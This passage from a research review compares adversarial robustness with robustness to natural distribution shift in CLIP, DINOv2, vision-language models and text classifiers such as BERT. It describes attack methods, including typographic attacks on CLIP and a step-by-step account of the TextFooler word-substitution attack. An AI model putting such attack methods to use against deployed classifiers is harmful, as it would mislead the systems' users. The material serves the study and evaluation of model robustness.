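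The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Under NES, the CLIP ResNet-50 kept 17.7% accuracy and the standard one 1.1%, the reverse of the result on ImageNet. The standard models had only a new last layer fitted to CIFAR-10, so their features came from a different task. At least one attack also failed. The standard ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under BIM but 0% under DeepFool, so BIM missed errors that were close by.

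Together, the attacks show that CLIP has gained no protection against them, and on ImageNet smaller perturbations are usually enough to fool it than to fool standard models. It is less clear whether CLIP is more vulnerable than its clean accuracy would predict, since Wang and colleagues found that its average effective robustness to attack was about the same as that of the standard models.

CLIP also does worse on synthetic shifts. On ImageNet-C, the CLIP ResNet-50 scores 26.7% and the standard one 39.2%, though again most of the gap may come from clean accuracy. The difference is more striking on ImageNet-P, which measures how often the predicted label changes across a series of pictures as noise, brightness or position varies slightly from one to the next. The CLIP model's predictions change about twice as often as the standard model's (113.7 against 57.9, on a scale where AlexNet scores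 100), even though these small variations aren't adversarial.

### Words written on the picture

CLIP is also vulnerable to typographic attacks, which hardly affect ordinary classifiers. If someone writes the name of another class on a picture, CLIP often predicts that class. The attack needs no gradients, and it lies outside the usual Lp budgets because the writing is visible to anyone.

Wang and colleagues printed a random wrong class name in eight places on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The standard ResNet-50 still labelled 68.7% of them correctly and almost never gave the printed name. The CLIP version labelled 22.6% correctly and gave the printed name for 40.4%. Across this set and a similar one made from CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy was on average 34.7 percentage points lower than the standard models'.

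Text in a picture often matches its caption, so learning to read helps CLIP in training. This gives CLIP a new feature that is useful on ordinary pictures but easy for an attacker to exploit. However, typographic attacks only test whether a model relies on writing. A model that ignored writing could still be easy to fool with tiny changes to the pixels.

### Why varied data might help with only one of them

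One explanation is that varied data changes which features a model learns, while nothing in CLIP's training limits how much a tiny change to an image can affect those features. A photograph of a lion in a zoo and a cartoon of a lion both tend to have captions with the word "lion". To match both pictures with their captions, the image encoder has to respond to something they share and ignore the background and style. Differences in background and style are large in pixel terms, and natural shifts involve differences of this kind.

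Radford and colleagues used random cropping as their only augmentation, and the loss is computed only on the cropped pictures. It is therefore the same whether or not a change of 1/255 would move a picture's embedding far away. Adversarial training penalizes this sensitivity because its loss includes the worst nearby picture. In terms of the two made-up classifiers from earlier, training on captions could shift a model from the background feature of model A towards the many faint traces of model B, which survive a change of background but are very easy to attack.

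This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it as a whole, though there is good evidence for the part about data. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) recount in *Interpreting CLIP* that when Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet pictures with their original internet captions in 2022, its robustness to natural shift disappeared. The training method and the use of captions were the same, so the gain must have come from the wider range of pictures and text in CLIP's usual training data.

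Crabbé and colleagues also found that in many of the CLIP models that withstand natural shift, a few numbers in the encoder's embedding are typically several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They found no such outliers in the models without this robustness, and fitting a robust model to ImageNet made the outliers shrink. They did not test attacks, so we don't know whether the outliers make a model easier or harder to fool.

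Another of their results suggests a different explanation for CLIP's weakness under attack. CLIP encoders represent unusually many concepts, many of which share the same dimensions. Gorton and Lewis believe this sharing, called superposition, makes networks easy to attack. The CLIP models trained only on ImageNet captions also have superposition, although they do not withstand natural shift. If superposition is the cause, those models should be as easy to attack as the original CLIP and easier than a standard classifier trained on the same pictures. If the cause is only that the loss ignores small changes, there is no obvious reason to expect them to differ from the standard classifier.

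### Test-like pictures in the training data

All this assumes that CLIP withstands natural shift. A sceptic could argue that CLIP may instead have trained on pictures like those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, since its training data came from a large part of the internet, which is full of paintings and sketches. These test sets would then be a shift only for models trained on ImageNet photographs.

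Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs are newer than the training data.

Wang and colleagues thought this check was too weak, so they removed test pictures that closely resembled any in YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data, and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on a set of artificially stylised pictures. They conclude that overlap with the training data explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shift. This is weak evidence, because the pictures they removed may also have been the easiest, and ImageNetV2 is the natural shift on which CLIP gains least.

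Retraining CLIP without the training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures is a much better test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes such an experiment with LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures. The researchers removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million pictures, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture, measuring similarity by the cosine between CLIP embeddings. They then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one, so the remaining pictures were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

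For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the most similar pictures accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The same kind of deletion lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5% and made almost no difference on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

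But deleting the closest matches still leaves many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, a less similar sketch of a dog or a sketch of a cat can remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the rest of the dataset. At least 7.9% of the 200 million pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Even after the 2023 study had removed the closest matches to all its test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions.

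They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier had marked as natural. This model did much worse on renditions, so they conclude that CLIP's success on them comes largely from training on renditions. The two studies are compatible, because CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test pictures but does seem to need pictures in the same style.

Radford and colleagues had already found a sign of this when CLIP was only 88% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which resemble almost nothing in its training data. A simple linear classifier on the raw pixels did better. They write that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization".

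For the question of this section, the dispute changes what CLIP's results can prove. On paintings and sketches, CLIP has mostly learned the new distribution, and a supporter of the single-cause view could fairly say that this was never robustness to shift in the first place. The argument works less well for ObjectNet. Its photographs show ordinary objects in an ordinary style, none of them were in the training data, and the CLIP ResNet-50 scores 39.8% on them against 35.8% for the standard one, despite being 16 points less accurate on ImageNet. (How large the advantage looks also depends on which dataset serves as the baseline, which a later section takes up.)

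The source of the gain matters less to someone choosing a model. Whatever the source, CLIP's high accuracy on shifted photographs did not predict how well it would do under attack.

### Newer encoders and models that answer questions

Image encoders more recent than CLIP, which dates from 2021, are also easy to attack. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked three vision transformers on ImageNetV2 pictures with a budget of 2/255. PGD succeeded on at least 99.8% of the pictures. Their own attack uses no labels and is designed only to move the embedding and disturb the model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the picture). It succeeded on 97 to 98%.

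DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learned from 142 million pictures without captions, so it can help to show whether captions are to blame. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked it with 50 steps of PGD at 3/255. They also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, SigLIP, learned from pictures and captions, as CLIP did. SIA is a stronger attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the picture. Without any defence, the scores in per cent were:

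| Model and task | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DINOv2, finding pictures of the same place | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| PaliGemma, yes/no questions | 95.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| PaliGemma, questions about numbers | 72.7 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma, other questions | 77.1 | 51.8 | 32.7 |

DINOv2's collapse shows that a model can be this fragile without training on captions. PaliGemma's smaller losses don't show that SigLIP is more robust to attack, because the attacker ignored the question and only pushed SigLIP's output away from its original value, which is a much less direct goal than causing a wrong answer. Guessing also gets about half the yes/no questions right. The results from Belousov and colleagues show that the weakness persists in newer encoders, but not how it relates to accuracy on new photographs, because they did not test either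 model on natural shifts.

Ordinary edits also move these embeddings. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit to pictures, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and measured how far the embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2 models spread out. They found that the models were generally not robust, though the vision transformers were steadier than the ResNets. Glass blur lowered a zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. Accuracy on a picture's edited versions fell roughly linearly as its embeddings spread further. This fits the idea that training leaves the encoder free to react strongly to small changes, although some of these edits are quite visible.

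*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) seems to show much more robustness in two models that answer questions about pictures. Under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, fell only from 87.4% to 79.0%. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 42.8% to 33.0%.

The attack was probably too weak to support that reading. It took as few as five steps at the smallest budget, and Llama's accuracy went back up to 36.2% when the budget doubled to 16/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. At the largest budget, 255/255, the attacker could have replaced the picture with a blank one, and LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Some of its correct answers must come from the question alone or from the lenient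 scoring, which accepted any answer that contained the right one or was part of it. Llama's score without an attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up.

Fox and colleagues cite stronger attacks on models of this kind. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein showed that changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions that OpenFlamingo, another open model, generated for a picture.

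## Does the same separation appear in text classifiers

A text classifier labels a piece of writing, for example as a "positive" or "negative" film review, and it can fail in the same two ways as an image classifier. Natural shift in text is a change of source, subject or genre. For example, a classifier trained on long reviews by ordinary film-goers may have to label one-line reviews by critics, or posts on Twitter. An attacker searches for a few words or letters to replace in a single text so that the classifier changes its label but a reader would not.

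Text has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Any replaced word is visible, and one word can reverse the correct label. Researchers therefore require the new text to mean nearly the same as the old one, and they estimate the similarity automatically during the search. If the estimate is poor, some attacks counted as successful change the meaning enough to change the correct label.

### New sources of text

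Older text classifiers start from word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that each represent a word, and learn the rest from labelled examples. Pretrained transformers such as BERT first learn from billions of words of unlabelled text and then train briefly on the task. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models of both kinds on seven datasets. They created distribution shifts either by splitting a dataset on a recorded attribute, such as the type of food in restaurant reviews, or by training on one dataset and testing on another for the same task.

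One such pair is IMDb, which has full-length reviews by the public, and SST-2, which has short reviews by critics. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Trained and tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Trained and tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec embeddings | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, GloVe embeddings | 91.3 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 82.1 |
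| Convolutional network, GloVe embeddings | 91.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

Among the models trained on IMDb, BERT Base is less than a point more accurate than the two GloVe networks on clean data, but almost 8 points more accurate than either on SST-2. Higher clean accuracy therefore can't explain much of its advantage. When the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the convolutional network lost slightly less accuracy than BERT Base (3.8 points against 4.4), though it started 7 points lower.

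The models differed most in judging how similar two sentences are. When the test moved from image captions to video captions, an LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94. Some other shifts were too mild to separate the models. BERT Base was trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters.

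Larger models did not have smaller drops. BERT Large lost more than BERT Base when moved from SST-2 to IMDb, and much more when moved from headlines to another set of news sentences (24.7 points of correlation against 17.1). RoBERTa, which was trained on more data than BERT, usually lost less. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the quantity of text can't be the whole reason, because the GloVe embeddings were trained on about 840 billion words and BERT on about 3 billion.

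These results probably make pretrained models look better than they are. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that IMDb and SST-2 are too alike to be a serious test. They trained T5, another pretrained transformer, on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, but only 49.9% on tweets, with three possible labels. They looked for datasets that caused large drops, so their figures are no more typical than the earlier ones. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than older ones when exposed to noisy data.

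### Searching for words to replace

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is the best-known attack on such models. The attacker sees only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. For a text X with label Y, the search works as follows:

1. Delete each word w in turn and measure how far the classifier's score for Y falls. This is the word's importance, F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion changes the label, the rise in the new label's score counts too.
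2. Take the most important word, leaving out function words such as "the" and "none", and list up to 50 words whose embeddings are closest to it.
3. Drop candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change an automatic measure of the sentence's meaning too much.
4. Try each remaining candidate in the text. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the meaning closest to the original, and stop.
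5. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the score for Y most, and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test examples per dataset. Accuracies before and after it, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
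| News topics (AG) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |

BERT Base trained on IMDb was 87.6% accurate on critics' reviews but only 13.6% accurate under adversarial attack. The two figures come from separately trained copies of the model, but their clean accuracies differ by less than a percentage point. The attack changed an average of 6.1% of the words in a review, or about 13 out of 215.

BERT's accuracy depends far more on which words are replaced than on how many. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the short film reviews but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The gap resembles the one between random noise and adversarial perturbations in images.

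BERT was harder to attack than the older networks on every dataset, and it also performed better under shift. The attacker also had to change more words and query the model about twice as often on IMDb. This gives some support to Yi and colleagues' suggestion that pretrained language models cope with new text because small changes affect them less. But the gain in adversarial robustness was small. Although pretraining cut the performance loss from IMDb to SST-2 by more than half, an attacker could still fool BERT on 85% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

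### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

The main objection to these figures is that many of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing. In one example, TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling", so a classifier that changes its label to "negative" may well be right.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the TextFooler attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the 4 they considered necessary. In half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. The researchers then tightened the attack's constraints by raising the minimum similarity between each word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring the sentence embeddings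 to be almost identical, and rejecting new grammatical errors. Average ratings rose to about 4. The share of correctly labelled texts that the attack caused BERT to mislabel fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

Given BERT's clean accuracies, those success rates mean that its accuracy under attack is now about 78% on IMDb and 92% on Yelp, drops of 13 and 5 points. Both drops are still larger than the 4 points BERT loses between IMDb and SST-2, but far smaller than the 41 points T5 lost between Amazon reviews and tweets. Most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of robustness therefore depends on how strictly one defines a synonym.

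Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further. They showed people single replacements from four attacks, with a few words of context, because readers of a long text may overlook a changed word. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements reached "somewhat agree" on the question of whether the change kept the meaning, and the other three attacks did worse. An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is. If p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and v the share of valid replacements, then

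share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with three replacements has only a 1.4% chance of being valid. An estimated 96% to 99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

That estimate is probably too harsh. The formula treats replacements as independent, but if good synonyms are concentrated in certain texts, more attacks will consist entirely of good synonyms than it predicts. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is instead generous, because readers would object more to several changes together. A change of meaning also doesn't always change the correct label. For example, a positive review can still be positive after "great" is replaced with "gargantuan".

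The attacks look better when people assign labels instead of judging meaning, though results vary by task. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for original and altered texts agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. For the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, where one word matters more, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly. One bad example replaced "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised engineer". In another human evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rated TextFooler generally the best of the attacks it compared, with replacements that fitted their context well.

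### Attacks that people have checked

Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) answered the objection by having people check the examples. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The methods include substituting synonyms, introducing typing errors, paraphrasing, and adding irrelevant text such as a random web address. For the automatic attacks, the researchers kept an example only if it fooled all three models used to build the benchmark, and they limited word-level attacks to 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in only if at least four chose the original label.

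Average scores in per cent were:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Some of the attacks therefore cause real mistakes that people would not make. ELECTRA and DeBERTa differ by half a point on GLUE but by 19 points on AdvGLUE, so clean accuracy predicts robustness to attack as poorly here as it did for the matched pairs of image models.

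Filtering discarded about 90% of the automatically generated examples. The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* attributes this to changed meanings and confused readers, but according to the paper's breakdown, most of the discarded examples were removed before anyone read them. An automatic filter removed 60 to 80% of the examples because they did not fool all the models or changed too many words. Readers then rejected roughly 50 to 70% of the rest. By that count, roughly 30 to 50% of the attacks that people saw were valid. This is much higher than the 1 to 4% that Hauser and colleagues estimated, but the automatic filter had already removed the most heavily altered texts.

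AdvGLUE scores differ from the usual adversarial accuracy because the automatic part of the benchmark contains only texts on which an attack had already succeeded, much as ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. On the film reviews in SST-2, TextFooler fooled the original models on 95% of the sentences they had labelled correctly, but the rate fell to 9% after filtering. That 9% is probably too low, because the filter also removed valid examples that fooled just one model, but it is close to the 5 to 15% that Morris and colleagues found with their strict limits. These results suggest that known word substitutions which people accept can fool BERT on perhaps one text in ten, and a better search might find more.

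### Studies that measure both

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), tested ChatGPT and nine other models on adversarial text and on text from a shifted distribution, without training them for the tasks. The adversarial texts were 576 examples from AdvGLUE and 1,200 from ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. The shifted texts were product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart and a set of medical diagnoses, both released in 2022, after the period covered by ChatGPT's training data.

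ChatGPT had the best results on both, except on the Flipkart reviews, where it tied with DeBERTa Large at an F1 score of 60.6 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). On adversarially altered film reviews, DeBERTa was wrong 66.9% of the time and ChatGPT 39.9%. Two models that do equally well on one shifted test can therefore differ greatly under attack.

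Across all ten models, the correlation between the Flipkart score and the error rate on attacked film reviews is almost exactly zero. But DeBERTa, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and not to classify sentiment, did worse than guessing. Without it, the correlation is −0.39, meaning that models that do better on Flipkart also tend to make fewer mistakes under attack. Ten models and 148 attacked film reviews are too few to settle the matter. The study also doesn't report accuracy on unattacked reviews, so a model may do badly under attack just because it is bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues themselves doubt that product reviews were new to ChatGPT.

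Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets. Most of the shifted sets come from another source, but four contain texts that people or programs wrote to fool a model. For most tasks, accuracy on the shifted sets rose with clean accuracy, as it does for images. The clearest exception was toxic comment detection, where classifiers became less accurate on AdvCivil, a set of comments altered by automatic attacks, as they became more accurate on ordinary comments.

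The mix of labels may explain part of what looks like strong evidence of separation. One untrained model scored 10.6% on the ordinary comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while another scored 89.7% and 20.2%. If roughly a tenth of the ordinary comments and four fifths of AdvCivil are toxic, the first model's scores are about what a model would get by labelling everything toxic, and the second's are about what it would get by labelling nothing toxic. A classifier that learns to label fewer comments toxic would then improve on the ordinary comments and get worse on AdvCivil, whether or not it had become easier to attack.

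In the same study, GPT-3.5 given only instructions was less accurate than the fine-tuned T5 on Amazon reviews (85.6% against 90.9%). It was much more accurate on tweets (68.3% against 49.9%) and on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier (74.5% against 47.4%). Here the two kinds of robustness improved together. But Amazon reviews are not GPT-3.5's training distribution, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the test sets were in its training data.

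*DecodingTrust* (2023) also evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both kinds of robustness, in separate parts of a broad assessment. Its shift test is partly synthetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the test rewrites SST-2 sentences in other styles by paraphrasing them or replacing words (for example, "do" with "doth"). Attackers also replace words, but they search for the most damaging replacement, which this test does not do. A low correlation between two tests of this kind would be weak evidence about how models handle text from new sources.

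The most direct comparison for language models is *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab et al., December 2024), which tested methods designed for one kind of robustness on both kinds. It found "limited transferability" between the two, with results that depended on the model and the method. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, also lists them as separate dimensions that may conflict. Robustness to distribution shift is harder to test in current models because their training data covers most public text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that earlier work considers many tests of distribution shift too weak, and that researchers have no agreed model of ordinary language use.

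### Adversarially trained text models under shift

The text evidence mostly addresses whether models that handle new sources well also withstand attack. The image evidence was strongest in the opposite direction, where adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but barely improved accuracy on ImageNetV2.

The same experiment is hard to do with text because adversarial training protects text models poorly. FreeLB, which adds worst-case noise to the word embeddings during training, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score only from 50.2% to 50.5%. SMART, a related method, raised RoBERTa's score to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7% by training on examples the attack generated, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change.

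Yuan and colleagues tested FreeLB under distribution shift. On the eleven BOSS test sets that weren't designed to fool a model, it raised the score on seven and lowered it on four, with an average gain of 0.7 points. For toxic comments, it gained 6.1 points on the adversarial set AdvCivil and lost 1.6 and 0.9 on the two other shifted sets, as we would expect if robustness to attack and robustness to shift were separate properties. However, it also lost 1.5 points on ordinary comments, so it may just have become more likely to label any comment toxic. FreeLB also barely protects against attack, so we can't use these results to judge whether such protection helps with shift.

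The defence that Hauser and colleagues built for BERT is a better candidate. During training, they replaced important words with loosely similar ones. At test time, the system makes eight copies of each text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (apart from function words) and adds up the scores. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 3.9% on news topics and from 90.5% to 4.4% on Yelp, while accuracy on clean text fell by less than a point. They seem to have applied the test-time step to attacks already found against the network alone, so an attacker who searched against the whole system might succeed more often.

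If the defence holds up, the text equivalent of the ImageNetV2 test would be to train it on IMDb and test it on critics' reviews and tweets. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence from text supports only half of the separation, that good accuracy on new sources does not guarantee resistance to attack. The evidence for that half is also weaker than it is for CLIP, because pretrained text models are somewhat harder to attack than the models they replaced.

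## Does the way of measuring create the separation

Much of the evidence that adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift are separate relies on accuracy under attack at one perturbation budget, distance from a fitted line, and a few test sets. Each of these could hide a real link between the two or produce a false one.

### When every ordinary model scores near zero

Attacks at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 make models without adversarial training misclassify almost every image, even though some are several times harder to attack than others. A correlation computed at that budget therefore mostly compares adversarially trained models with all the rest.

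Suppose five ordinary models have a clean accuracy of 76%, and the share of pictures each model classifies correctly under attack halves each time the attack budget grows by an amount h that varies by model. Three adversarially trained models have a clean accuracy of 64% and a much larger h. Among the ordinary models, effective robustness (ρ) on new photographs rises with h, so the two kinds of robustness are positively correlated.

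| Model | h, in steps of 1/255 | ρ (points) | Accuracy at 0.5/255 (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 42.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarially trained (three alike) | 5.9 | 1.0 | 60.3 | 40.0 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and ρ is 0.01 at 4/255 and 0.48 at 0.5/255. Among the five ordinary models alone, it is 0.99 at 0.5/255. The correlation can also be misleadingly high. If the three adversarially trained models had a ρ of 3, it would be 0.87 at 4/255, nearly all of it due to the difference between the two groups.

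Trends can even reverse between groups of models. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports this reversal for the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies that a network uses to recognise objects. A wider band was associated with more robustness to attack among adversarially trained models but less among the others.

Taori and colleagues mostly avoided the floor by using small budgets. Ordinary models keep between 15% and 37% accuracy, averaged over the four attacks. Accuracy could still be at the floor under the stronger attacks, but the correlation with ρ on ImageNetV2 was close to zero even for the mildest attacks.

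Their results also include models that fall between the two groups. AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples in order to improve clean accuracy. The table compares EfficientNets of six sizes without and with AdvProp:

| Size | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 78.7 → 78.5 | 30.7 → 46.5 | −0.07 → −0.23 |
| B2 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 30.9 → 46.3 | +0.17 → −0.25 |
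| B3 | 81.1 → 81.1 | 31.8 → 51.1 | +0.17 → +0.29 |
| B4 | 82.6 → 82.7 | 34.2 → 50.7 | +0.17 → +0.42 |
| B5 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 32.4 → 50.2 | +0.25 → +0.51 |
| B6 | 84.1 → 84.8 | 34.3 → 50.7 | +0.14 → +0.75 |

Accuracy under attack rises by about 17 points on average, while ρ rises by about 0.1. The larger networks may gain a little, but the differences are about as large as the sampling error. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, one AdvProp model has a ρ of 7.5 points and an accuracy of 57.8%, the highest of any model trained without extra data. So ρ can reflect a benefit on some shifts.

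The floor therefore doesn't explain the near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2, though it could easily spoil a study that used only the 4/255 budget. The median distance to the nearest error would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on a fixed budget. Someone would have to measure it for all the models and report the correlation within each group.

### Too few ordinary models at low accuracy

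The effective robustness of adversarially trained models is uncertain because few ordinary models have the same clean accuracy. The three ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues tested with standard adversarial training have clean accuracies between 48% and 62%. In that range, the ordinary models are mostly old or very small networks such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet. An error in the fitted line there would change ρ by the same amount.

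The shape of the line matters too. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best linear fits, but they print no figures for a fit in plain percentages. A rough comparison is possible with two of the ordinary models that Recht and colleagues tested: ResNet-152, which went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the older classifier that went from 35.1% to 24.1%. The logit line through these two points is

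logit(new accuracy) = 0.98 · logit(original accuracy) − 0.55

The table compares its predictions with those of the straight line from the same study, for four of the 48 ResNet-50s. All figures are percentages.

| Training budget | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, measured | Straight line predicts | Logit line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
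| 4/255 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| 8/255 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.9 |

From ordinary training to adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, ρ rises by 2.9 points with the straight line and 2.3 points with the logit line. Adversarial training may therefore have a small real benefit on ImageNetV2 whichever line is used, but this benefit is much smaller than the 34-point gain under a mild attack.

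The choice of line matters more at lower clean accuracies. The 8/255 network that Taori and colleagues tested has a clean accuracy of 47.9%, where the two lines predict 33.0% and 34.8%. This 1.8-point gap is larger than the network's reported ρ of 1.35 points. Four other networks with clean accuracies between 44% and 55% were trained on heavy noise, three of them also against attacks. Their values of ρ are between −0.31 and +0.23, so the 1.35 may be peculiar to one network.

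The best reply to the objection comes from the ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet. These modern networks were weaker because they had less training data, yet they stayed on the line. The comparisons between AdvProp pairs don't rely on weak models, and neither do those between pairs with matched clean accuracy among the 48 ResNet-50s. To settle the question at low accuracy, someone could train ordinary ResNet-50s on less data until each matched an adversarially trained one in clean accuracy, then compare the two on every shifted test set.

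### Which test set counts as ordinary

When a comparison includes models that were not trained on ImageNet, the choice of baseline can change which models appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly had more effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly had more when the baseline was accuracy on images from YFCC.

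Suppose one model scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC, another scores 40% and 70%, and both get 43% on a shifted test set. Someone who looks only at ImageNet accuracy will expect less of the second model and be more impressed by its 43%, while someone who looks only at YFCC accuracy will be more impressed by the first. A model tends to do worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data, and this lowers the score the baseline predicts for it.

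Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both accuracies at once. With x and y for the accuracies on the two reference sets, the baseline is

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

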